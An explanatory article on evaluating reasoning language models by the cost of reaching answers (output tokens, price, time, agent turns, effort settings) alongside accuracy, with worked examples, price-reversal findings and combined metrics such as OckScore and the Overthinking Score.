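# Evaluating reasoning models on the cost of reaching an answer as well as on correctness

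## Reasoning models and what an accuracy score leaves out

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each piece continuing the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers and outside testers compare reasoning models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually publish each model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right.

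An accuracy score doesn't measure how much reasoning a model used to reach its answers, although the amount varies widely and customers pay for it. Since late 2024, several researchers have argued that accuracy scores are incomplete unless reported with cost, but it is harder to say exactly what the scores leave out.

In a hypothetical test, two reasoning models, A and B, each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A generates 1,000 tokens per question and Model B generates 10,000.

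### Tokens, traces and effort settings

A token is the chunk of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. Output tokens are all the tokens a model generates for a question, including both its working and its final answer. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of an English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. By that estimate, Model A writes about 750 words for each question and Model B about 7,500, though the final answer may be a single number in both cases.

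A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives a short example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the trace, the model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, notes that 21 goes into 147 exactly, and concludes that the answer is 21. A model that replies in a single pass produces no such trace. On harder questions, the trace also contains false starts, changes of approach and rechecks of earlier results. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found that its traces follow a regular pattern, in which the model states the goal, breaks the problem down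 until it has an interim answer, and then rechecks that answer or tries another route, often several times, before it replies.

Few users of the large commercial models can read traces like these. OpenAI does not return the trace to customers. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary written by a different model, and Google also offers summaries. All three companies still charge for the full trace. Customers therefore learn how long the trace was but cannot read it, and the token count may be all that an outsider comparing models knows about how an answer was reached.

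Providers also offer an effort setting, which lets customers influence how much a model reasons. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though few models support every step, and Anthropic's has five levels from "low" to "max". Anthropic's documentation page, *Effort*, describes the setting as a signal to the model and not a strict budget, so the same level produces a short trace on an easy question and a long one on a hard question. According to OpenAI, a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

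More effort often raises accuracy but also increases output. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at several effort settings on *OckBench*, a benchmark of 200 mathematics, coding and science questions. At medium effort it got 86% right with an average of 4,692 output tokens. At the "xhigh" setting it got 90% right with 13,271, so four more correct answers in every hundred took nearly three times the output. Returns can shrink further at the top of the scale. Anthropic warns that on Claude Fable 5.2 the "max" level often brings only a small gain over the level below it. The invented pair, A and B, could therefore be one model at two settings, the higher of which gained nothing on these questions.

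Every model has a maximum number of tokens, and customers can also set their own cap on the total. If a run reaches either limit before the model has given an answer, it is truncated, and the customer may receive no visible reply but still owe for the reasoning. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Benchmarks normally count a truncated run as a wrong answer.

### How a benchmark marks an answer

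Most benchmarks mark only the final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two questions, with their answer keys, that illustrate this. One is from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. It asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and offers four options. The key is A, "appeal to ignorance", so a marking program only needs to compare the model's letter with the key.

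The other comes from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Twelve letters, A to L, are randomly paired. Each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are then listed alphabetically. What is the probability that the last word contains G? There are 10,395 ways to pair the letters, and 1,920 of them put G in the last word. The probability is therefore 128/693, and the required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 821. Solving the problem means separating two cases and counting each correctly, but the marking program checks only whether the final answer is 821. A model that answers 821 gets the same mark whether it counted the pairings, had the problem in its training data or guessed.

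Other kinds of question need different marking methods. For mathematics and science, Du and colleagues extract the final answer by rule and require an exact match. For coding, they run the model's program against a set of tests. For open-ended answers, where "one half" and "0.5" should both pass, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes using a second language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the answer key. The usual summary score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt.

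The result is less solid than a percentage looks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from a research group that runs many such tests, points out that the wording of the prompt, the scoring method and even the choice of company through which a tester reaches the model can all shift the score. Answer keys contain errors too, and Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which correcting them changed the ranking of models. Suppose, though, that the testing of A and B went perfectly. The published table would read:

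| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The two models' rows in the table are identical, although Model A generated 100,000 tokens over the whole test and Model B generated a million. The table has no column for token counts. It also doesn't show whether the models missed the same 20 questions, or how many of Model B's misses were runs that hit the token limit.

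### How accuracy came to stand for reasoning

For a long time, accuracy was an adequate summary of a run, because models replied with a letter or a short phrase and used about the same number of tokens on a given question. Researchers then found that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers, and the outputs grew longer. According to Marjanović and colleagues, though, an ordinary model prompted this way tends to follow one approach and cannot go back and try another if it fails.

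In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, that accuracy kept improving as the model spent more time on a question. Developers and customers could now get higher accuracy by letting the model work longer. OpenAI's chart for AIME problems showed a logarithmic relation between accuracy and computation, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

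ARC Prize, the organisation behind the visual-puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, tested the model within a day. It wrote in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that once the amount of computation can vary, "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score". On the public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length first, scored 21%. But o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 0.3. On a second, partly private set, o1-preview led by 18% to 14%. ARC Prize predicted that charts of accuracy against computation would become common.

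Training pushed in the same direction. Developers build reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and they usually reward working that ends in a correct answer. DeepSeek trained a forerunner of R1 with rewards for accuracy and for following the required format. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer and its scores rose. Like an accuracy table, a reward of that kind does not account for length, so a correct answer receives the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000.

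Nwadike and colleagues observe that model announcements and technical reports still express progress as pass@1 or exact-match accuracy, even on tests whose makers say they measure "graduate-level reasoning". In practice, "reasoning" has come to mean the share of right answers. The habit persists because an answer key is easy to apply and leaves little to argue about. Judging the reasoning itself requires a standard for what counts as a good step, and access to traces that developers mostly withhold.

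They object that a model can reach a right answer in at least three ways. It may have memorised the answer, such as the name of a fallacy. It may have learned an association between words. For example, one commonsense question asks where a man who wants to be among people might go, and a model can link "people" to "populated areas" without any steps in between. Or it may have reasoned, which Nwadike and colleagues define as a search in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. As a model becomes familiar with a type of question, its reasoning can become more like recall or association. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by following the pattern.

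They therefore rank final-answer scores at "Level 0", the bottom of their scale of evidence about reasoning. In their view, these scores are good evidence that a model can do the task but don't help diagnose how it does it. Even for these scores, they want testers to state the token limit and the other conditions of the run. Their argument gives only limited support to counting tokens. They place trace length just one level higher and call it weak evidence, because a trace may be a rationalisation with little connection to the computation that produced the answer. They want tests of whether the steps are correct and whether the answer depends on them, neither of which a token count can show.

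### The argument for reporting cost

The case against accuracy-only reporting has three premises.

1. Models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in process cost, meaning what it took to reach the answers in tokens, money, time or actions.
2. The difference partly reflects different ways of working.
3. Those ways of working bear on expense, on reliability or on oversight, the task of judging whether a model's work can be trusted.

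If all three hold, a report of accuracy alone omits something its readers need.

Real models resemble A and B. On OckBench, GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0% right with an average of 3,177 output tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting got 82.5% right with 83,585, about 26 times as many. The gap would probably be narrower on an ordinary set of questions, because Du and colleagues chose questions on which models differ most in output length, and the two models ran at different effort settings. DeepSeek's run still cost about half as much money because its tokens are so much cheaper. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller token gap on logic puzzles that had not been chosen for differences in length. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.76 with 6,232 tokens per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 with 14,416.

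It is much less certain how far such gaps reflect different ways of working. Suppose a model has arrived at 21 in the greatest common divisor example. It could check that answer by dividing both numbers by 21 and noting that the results, 51 and 22, have no common factor, or it could run the whole procedure again. On a hard problem, those two habits might produce very different token counts, but so might wordiness or a token limit. Kaiser and colleagues traced much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor showing to truncation, since it often reached its token limit before finishing a puzzle but was usually right when it did finish. Length alone is also a poor guide to how a model works. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models solving puzzles, found almost no correlation between the number of tokens and a score for the structure of the working (r = −0.05).

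If Model B does just what Model A does in ten times as many words, its only drawbacks are the added expense, waiting time and reading time. At 250 words a minute, a person needs three minutes to check one of Model A's traces and half an hour to check one of Model B's. If the two models work differently, the extra 9,000 tokens could contain checks that make Model B's answers safer to rely on, or they could be overthinking, which is reasoning that continues past the point where it improves the answer.

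The opposing view is that only correctness matters, because someone who uses a right answer doesn't need to know how many words the model wrote before it. Token use also falls, often quickly. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.7 came within two percentage points of its predecessor's accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens.

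## What counts as cost: tokens, money, time and repeated runs

Researchers measure process cost in output tokens, money, elapsed time, energy and, for models that act on a computer, the number of steps. Two models often rank differently depending on the unit. On OckBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used far more tokens than GPT-5.4 but cost less. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that, on a different set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated about 58 million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 130 million, but Opus 4.6 cost more to test because Anthropic charges more per token. Anyone who claims that one model is more efficient than another therefore needs to name the unit.

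### Output tokens and the bill

Evaluators usually measure cost in output tokens, mostly because they have no better unit. Providers bill for reasoning traces even when they hide them, so a token count is available for almost every commercial model. That count largely determines the price of a reply and how long it takes.

One weakness of the token count is that customers have to trust the provider's figure. Someone who pays for 12,000 tokens of reasoning and receives a 500-token answer can't recount the reasoning tokens, because the text is hidden. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026), a paper on how to value and price tokens, cites work on commercial services to show that even measuring the amount of hidden reasoning can be difficult.

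The other weakness is that the same text can come to a different number of tokens for different models, because each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If 750 words come to 1,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 1,250 with another, the model using the second tokenizer would look 25% wordier even if both models had written the same thing.

Artificial Analysis therefore uses two units. "Native tokens" come from the model's own tokenizer, and prices generally refer to them. "OpenAI tokens" come from a single OpenAI tokenizer, which the company applies to every model's text when it compares speeds. Converting between them requires the text, so outsiders can't convert a hidden trace. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of its tests from the token counts that providers report, and uses a standard tokenizer in the rare cases where there are none. Different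 tokenizers may fully explain a 20% gap in token counts between two developers' models, but almost certainly not a tenfold gap.

### From the price of a token to the price of an answer

Providers quote prices per million tokens, with a lower price for input (the text a customer sends) than for output. The cost of one question is

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens).

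Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, apply this formula to eight commercial models and describe in detail a pair of runs on an AIME problem. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers match and the grand prize if all four do. If she has won a prize, what is the probability that it is the grand prize? Of the 210 possible draws, 115 match at least two of her numbers and one matches all four, so the probability is 1/115. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116.

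GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both answered 116, and the solutions they displayed took the same route.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Output tokens used | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Calculation | 1,023 × $14 ÷ 1,000,000 | 12,335 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 |
| Cost of the output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

The question is so short that the input adds at most a few hundredths of a cent. Gemini 3 Flash's price per token is 4.7 times lower than GPT-5.2's, but it used 12 times as many tokens, so its answer cost 2.6 times as much. A model with a lower price per token costs less per answer only if the ratio of the token counts is smaller than the ratio of the prices. On this problem, Gemini 3 Flash would have had to finish within about 4,770 tokens to match GPT-5.2's cost.

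### How often the cheaper model costs more

Chen and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur by running the eight models on nine sets of questions, 11,872 in all, covering mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, factual recall and open-ended chat. They added each model's input and output prices to get a "listed price", which is how practitioners told them they compare models. Comparing all 28 pairs of models on each of the nine sets gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of these, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. The rate was lowest on the chat questions, at 10.7%, and highest on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, at 32.1%. Over all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 to run, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2, although its listed price was 78% lower.

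Since the prices are fixed, a reversal can only come from the number of tokens. To find out which tokens were responsible, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals per question set fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Agreement between the ranking by price and the ranking by cost, on a scale where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.56 to 0.87. Differences in input and in the length of the visible answers account for the remaining reversals. Gemini 3 Flash used about 209 million reasoning tokens on the nine sets, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million.

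Which model costs less depends on the questions, so no single correction factor would make list prices reflect actual costs. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $16 and GPT-5.2 cost $69. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and GPT-5.2 cost $35.

The study's most quoted figure is a 28-fold reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. But Chen and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off, so the figure compares a reasoning model with one that answered directly. Among models that all reasoned, they report a 6.2-fold gap. By the costs listed in the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 is also involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without it, the reversal rate is 30 in 189, or about 16%, which is a fairer estimate for reasoning models and still too high for a buyer to ignore.

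*The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later study of effort settings, also notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. Some of the cheaper runs may therefore have been worse, and a customer could have narrowed some of the gaps by choosing a different setting. *The Price of Thinking* treats the model and its effort setting together as what a customer buys, which seems the right unit for any comparison of cost.

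In May 2026, Chen and colleagues revised the paper to cover 12 sets of tasks, including some in which the model acts as an agent. The share of reversals rose to 32%. In the revision's main example, Gemini 3 Flash is listed at 80% less than GPT-5.4 but costs 38% more. Because the tasks and the models both changed, the higher share isn't evidence that prices became less informative between March and May. Besides reasoning tokens, Chen and colleagues now also attribute reversals to the number of rounds an agent takes to finish a task, which can differ tenfold between models.

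Other testers have also found that a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task, about 15% more than Opus 4.8, entirely because it used more tokens. Anthropic's temporary one-third discount at the time would have lowered that to about $1.53, making Sonnet 5 the cheaper model. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. As a result, some open-weight models cost more per question despite a lower price per token.

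A model with a low price per token can still be cheap per task. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a cost per task of $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.99 for GPT-5.5, which scored 11 points higher. The gap in price per token was too large for any plausible difference in the number of tokens used to make DeepSeek V4 Pro the more expensive model.

### The same question asked again

A single run is a poor measure of what a question costs. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME problems six times, with identical wording, to GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. This ratio reached 9.7 on one problem for GPT-5 Mini, but never exceeded 2.9 for GPT-5.2 or 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

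This variation limits how well anyone can predict a bill. Chen and colleagues predicted the cost of a question from the five most similar questions the model had already answered. Their average error was 3.1 cents, compared with 4.0 cents for guessing the model's average cost every time. The method was weakest on the models whose costs varied most, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better method might reduce the error but could not remove the part that comes from the model's randomness.

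Variation between runs matters less for benchmarks, because it largely averages out over hundreds of questions. It matters more for worked examples like the lottery problem, where a second run might have given a different ratio. That example illustrates how a reversal happens, but the evidence that reversals are common comes from the 252 comparisons.

Repeated runs also add to the cost, because a customer who resends a question after a poor reply or a truncated run pays for both attempts. *The Price of Thinking* notes that Chen and colleagues did not sort paid attempts by how they ended, so their totals combine money spent on answers with money spent on runs that never reached one.

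### Agents, turns and cached input

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a program or opening a file. Each action and its result make up one turn. The number of turns is a natural measure of cost, and it varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports turns per task on GDPval-AA, which tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra also scored slightly lower than Sol, so some of the turns it skipped may have been useful. Effort settings also have a large effect, with Claude Sonnet 5 taking about six times as many turns at its highest setting as at its lowest.

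An agent's total input tokens grow faster than its number of turns, because the model has no memory between turns and the agent's software normally resends the whole history of the task each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a 24-turn task sends 300,000 input tokens in total. A 60-turn task has 2.5 times as many turns but sends 1.83 million input tokens, about six times as many.

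Providers store the processed form of text they have received and charge much less when the same text is sent again. OpenAI discounts this cached input by 90% on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million new ones.

These discounts make a large difference to the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose tests are now mostly agent work. In a full run at its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million output tokens and processed 1.68 billion input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' release page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The output cost $2,715 at $50 per million tokens. The input would have cost $16,800 at the full price of $10 per million, but only $1,680 if every token had come from the cache. A comparison based on output tokens alone omits the input cost.

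A model can still cost more to use than its predecessor after a discount on cached input. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model still cost 20% more per task than its predecessor ($3.76 versus $3.14) because it generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

### Cost per task

Because price lists are a poor guide to cost, Artificial Analysis began reporting each model's average cost, time and output tokens per task in June 2026. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens a model used by the prices for input, cached input and output. For the cached share, it uses live measurements of how often the model's input comes from the cache, rather than the rate on the day of the test.

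When Artificial Analysis announced the measures, it described them as plain averages, the total divided by the number of tasks. Its current definition of cost per task weights each test by its share of the index. This matters because the tests differ so much in size and task length. One has 3,000 short factual questions and another has 91 long office tasks, and each counts for 15% of the index. In a plain average, the short questions would count far more than the office tasks. Weighting gives the office tasks much more influence, so the published figure is not the cost of a typical question.

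The index score is also a weighted blend of several tests, not a simple share of right answers, but it does allow cost comparisons between models with equal scores. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at their highest settings. Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. The two models had the same listed input and output prices, so the difference came mainly from how many tokens they used. Artificial Analysis gave 42 points to both GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost $0.25 per task, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost $1.40.

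These figures apply only to the tests that produced them, because cost per task depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times in the autumn of 2026, mostly to add harder tasks. It put Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task on September 1 and $7.63 on September 9. Its page *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives $10.85 and a score of 50. Astra now costs $6.24 per task and scores 57, so the two models are no longer level if both sets of figures come from the same version of the index. Their listed prices did not change over this period, but the tasks became longer and harder.

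The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.1's five settings ranged from 13.1 million output tokens to 143.7 million on the September index, an 11-fold difference, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from "xhigh" to "max", added one point and $1.04 per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the following figures for Astra on the newer index:

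| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

Moving from low to medium adds nine points and uses 8 million more tokens, while moving from medium to max adds five points and uses 36 million more. The size of the increase depends on the unit. From low to max, output tokens rise by a factor of 5.3, time per task by a factor of 6.2, and cost by a factor of 4.4, from $1.42 to $6.24.

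A model that scores higher than another can also cost less per task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of ARC Prize's visual puzzles, at $0.96 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% at $3.47. Newer releases can also lower the cost. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index and cost about 17% less per task.

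### Time and energy

Users notice how long they wait for an answer, and testers measure this time in several ways. The time before the answer begins includes the time the model spends reasoning. End-to-end response time runs from sending a request to receiving the last word. Artificial Analysis' time per task counts only the time a model spends generating tokens, so it leaves out waits for the programs an agent runs.

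Time depends on the provider's computers as well as on the model. Artificial Analysis' English and Korean pages for GPT-6 Astra list the same score, token count and cost, but one lists 19.2 minutes per task at 45 tokens a second and the other 22.2 minutes at 39. The model did the same work in both cases, but the service was slower in one. Token counts don't change with the load on the provider's machines, so they are the better measure for studying how a model reasons, but anyone choosing a model for a live service needs to know the time.

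A model that writes a longer trace usually takes longer to answer. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task at its highest setting, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes. Sonnet 4.6 took longer because it wrote more. Grok 4.3, the fastest of the leading models, took 1.5 minutes.

Energy would be the best unit for anyone concerned with electricity use or emissions, but outsiders can rarely measure it for commercial models, and Artificial Analysis doesn't measure it. Tokens are a poor substitute, because a large model generally does more computation per token than a small one, and the energy used also depends on the hardware. Converting tokens to energy would require knowing the model's size, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. Price is no better, since it also reflects profit margins and promotions.

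### What the tests themselves cost

Long reasoning has made benchmarks expensive to run. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis had spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others, or less than $30 each. Later models cost more. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* gives the cost as $859 for GPT-5.1, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, the output tokens and input tokens would come to about $4,400 if all the input were billed at the cheaper cached rate. The actual bill must have been higher because some of the input cannot come from the cache.

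Expense limits repeated runs the most, even though they are the only way to measure how much a model's cost and answers vary. Artificial Analysis runs some of its tests five times but others, including the 91 office tasks, only once. In the price reversal study, running all eight models once on the 11,872 questions cost about $3,500. Chen and colleagues repeated runs with three of those models, on 60 of the questions.

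## Measures that combine accuracy with tokens

The simplest way to combine accuracy with tokens is to divide accuracy by the number of output tokens, but this favours models that give short answers and are often wrong. On OckBench, GPT-5.5 with no reasoning effort got 26% of the questions right with an average of 260 output tokens, or one correct answer per 1,000 tokens. At medium effort it got 86% right with an average of 4,692 tokens, or 0.18 correct answers per 1,000. Few customers would choose the no-effort setting, despite its better ratio. Several research groups have proposed more careful measures, but any single score requires a decision about how much accuracy a reduction in tokens is worth, and the groups decide this differently.

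### OckScore

Du and colleagues rank the models on OckBench by accuracy minus a penalty for length:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(T/10,000 + 1),

where accuracy is a percentage, T is the average number of output tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a doubling of length costs more points when outputs are already long. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 costs 0.9 points, and going from 20,000 to 40,000 costs 5.1. The cost of a doubling never exceeds 6.9 points.

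Two settings of GPT-5.5 show how the score works:

| | Medium effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Average output tokens | 4,692 | 13,271 |
| Penalty | 10 × ln(1.4692) = 3.8 | 10 × ln(2.3271) = 8.4 |
| OckScore | 82.2 | 81.6 |

The medium setting comes first among the 37 combinations of model and effort that Du and colleagues tested, but this ranking depends on their choice of 10 as the penalty weight. The two logarithms differ by 0.46 and the two accuracies by 4 points, so the order would reverse at any weight below 4 ÷ 0.46, or about 8.7. The lead is also only 0.6 points, little more than one question, since each of the 200 questions is worth half a point.

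Du and colleagues use a token weight of 10, which lies between their two estimates, though they don't claim it is the right value. The first estimate, based on the trade-off among the best-performing models, was about 20, with a range of 13 to 29. For the second, they listed 22 orderings they expected within model families, such as newer models above older ones, and found that weights of about 2 to 6 satisfied the most. Most of the ranking stays the same when the weight changes. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement with the published ranking is 0.93 at a weight of 5, though it falls to 0.66 at a weight of 25.

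They describe the other constant, 10,000, as setting only the scale. That is true for very long outputs, but the leading models average fewer than 10,000 tokens, or only slightly more, so the constant also affects their ranking. If it were 1,000, GPT-5.5's medium setting would lead by 5.2 points, and if it were 100,000, xhigh would lead by 3.2.

Because Du and colleagues tuned OckScore to rank stronger and larger models higher, a high rank for those models is poor evidence that they reason more efficiently. Raw accuracy and token counts are better evidence. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the largest model got 67.5% right with 26,178 tokens, while the 9-billion-parameter model got 21.5% right with 116,222 and received an OckScore of −3.9.

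A model that uses few tokens can also outrank a more accurate one. Claude Opus 4.5 got 44.0% right with 1,068 tokens, for a combined score of 43.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.5% right with 20,979 tokens and scored 42.2. Someone who needs right answers would probably want Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 26-fold token gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 becomes a 19-point gap in OckScore. Du and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates both gaps. They ran representative models on a large pool of questions and kept those with an average accuracy between 10% and 90%. From these they selected the questions on which output length varied most: 100 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 40 in science.

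GPT-5.4's token count may also be too low. On the mathematics questions it averaged 4,646 tokens at low effort, 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, although its output rose with effort in coding and science. Du and colleagues count a run that ends in an error as wrong but leave it out of the token average, so the average may be missing some long runs.

Smaller gaps are common in other tests. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on one group of tasks while using about a fifth of the tokens. On another group, Sol scored 27.1 points higher than Sonnet but used about four times as many tokens. At OckScore's rate for long outputs, using five times as many tokens lowers the score by 16 points and using four times as many lowers it by 14, so Sonnet would have the higher OckScore on the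 first group and Sol on the second. The token counts are only roughly comparable because they come from different agent software.

OckScore also has more than one formula, so it helps to check which one a published score uses. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) uses the name for a version with a base-10 logarithm and a different reference length. In that version, doubling the output length always lowers the score by 3 points, and a model that writes less than the reference length gains points.

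### The Overthinking Score

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on LLMThinkBench, a set of 14 elementary tasks such as adding a list of numbers, sorting it or finding its median. A program generates new numbers for each test, so models can't have memorised the answers. The score needs a measure of brevity between 0 and 1, which they define as

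token efficiency = 1 − (T − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest),

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lowest and highest average token counts in the whole study. The Overthinking Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy (A) and token efficiency (E):

Overthinking Score = 2 × A × E ÷ (A + E).

A higher score is better, despite the measure's name. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and efficiency, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model with 90% accuracy and an efficiency of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

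The clearest result comes from two Microsoft models with 14 billion parameters each: Phi-4, which answers directly, and Phi-4-reasoning, a version with extra training on long reasoning. The published scores are consistent with efficiency falling from 1 at about 0 tokens to 0 at about 7,900. Phi-4 got 78.9% right with 379 tokens, so its efficiency is about 0.95 and its score is 2 × 0.789 × 0.95 ÷ (0.789 + 0.95), or 0.86. Phi-4-reasoning got 72.2% right with 6,066 tokens, so its efficiency is about 0.23 and its score is 0.35. On these easy tasks, the model with extra training used 16 times as many tokens and got fewer answers right. For example, Phi-4 used 47 tokens to divide 846 by 18. Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 because it found the correct answer by long division, then checked it by multiplying, by factorising both numbers and by estimating.

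Phi-4-reasoning is less accurate than Phi-4 and uses more tokens, so any sensible measure would rank it lower. The smaller versions are harder to rank. Phi-4-mini got 54.6% right with 292 tokens, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning got 70.2% right with 3,172. The Overthinking Score falls from 0.697 to 0.646 even though accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points. A reader who saw only the Overthinking Scores for both pairs would conclude that long reasoning hurt both models.

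A model's score also depends on which other models are in the study. Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.840 in the main results but 0.591 in a separate comparison of compressed models. Its accuracy and token count are the same in both, so the difference must come from the range of lengths among the models compared. Srivastava and colleagues report that removing individual models with extreme lengths moved the others by 1.3 places on average, so the order within one large study is fairly stable, but scores from different studies can't be compared.

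The formula gives 0.668 for Qwen3-14B and 0.727 for Qwen3-32B, but the paper swaps the two scores and recommends the 14B model partly on that basis. The token counts for OpenAI's models also appear to leave out hidden reasoning. In the comparison of effort settings, GPT-5 averages 20.5 tokens at medium effort and scores 0.989, but elsewhere the paper gives it an average of 992 tokens on the same kind of task, which would put its score at about 0.92. The finding that GPT-5's accuracy barely changes with effort still stands, but the paper doesn't show how many more tokens the extra effort uses.

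### The Token Economy Score

A customer deciding whether to turn reasoning on needs to know what it adds. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, measure this by comparing a reasoning model with a baseline that does not reason:

Token Economy Score = percentage points of accuracy gained ÷ (reasoning model's tokens ÷ baseline's tokens).

If reasoning adds five points and uses five times the tokens, the score is 1, which counts as breaking even. This threshold is a convention, since the value of more correct answers depends on how they will be used. If reasoning lowers accuracy, the score is negative.

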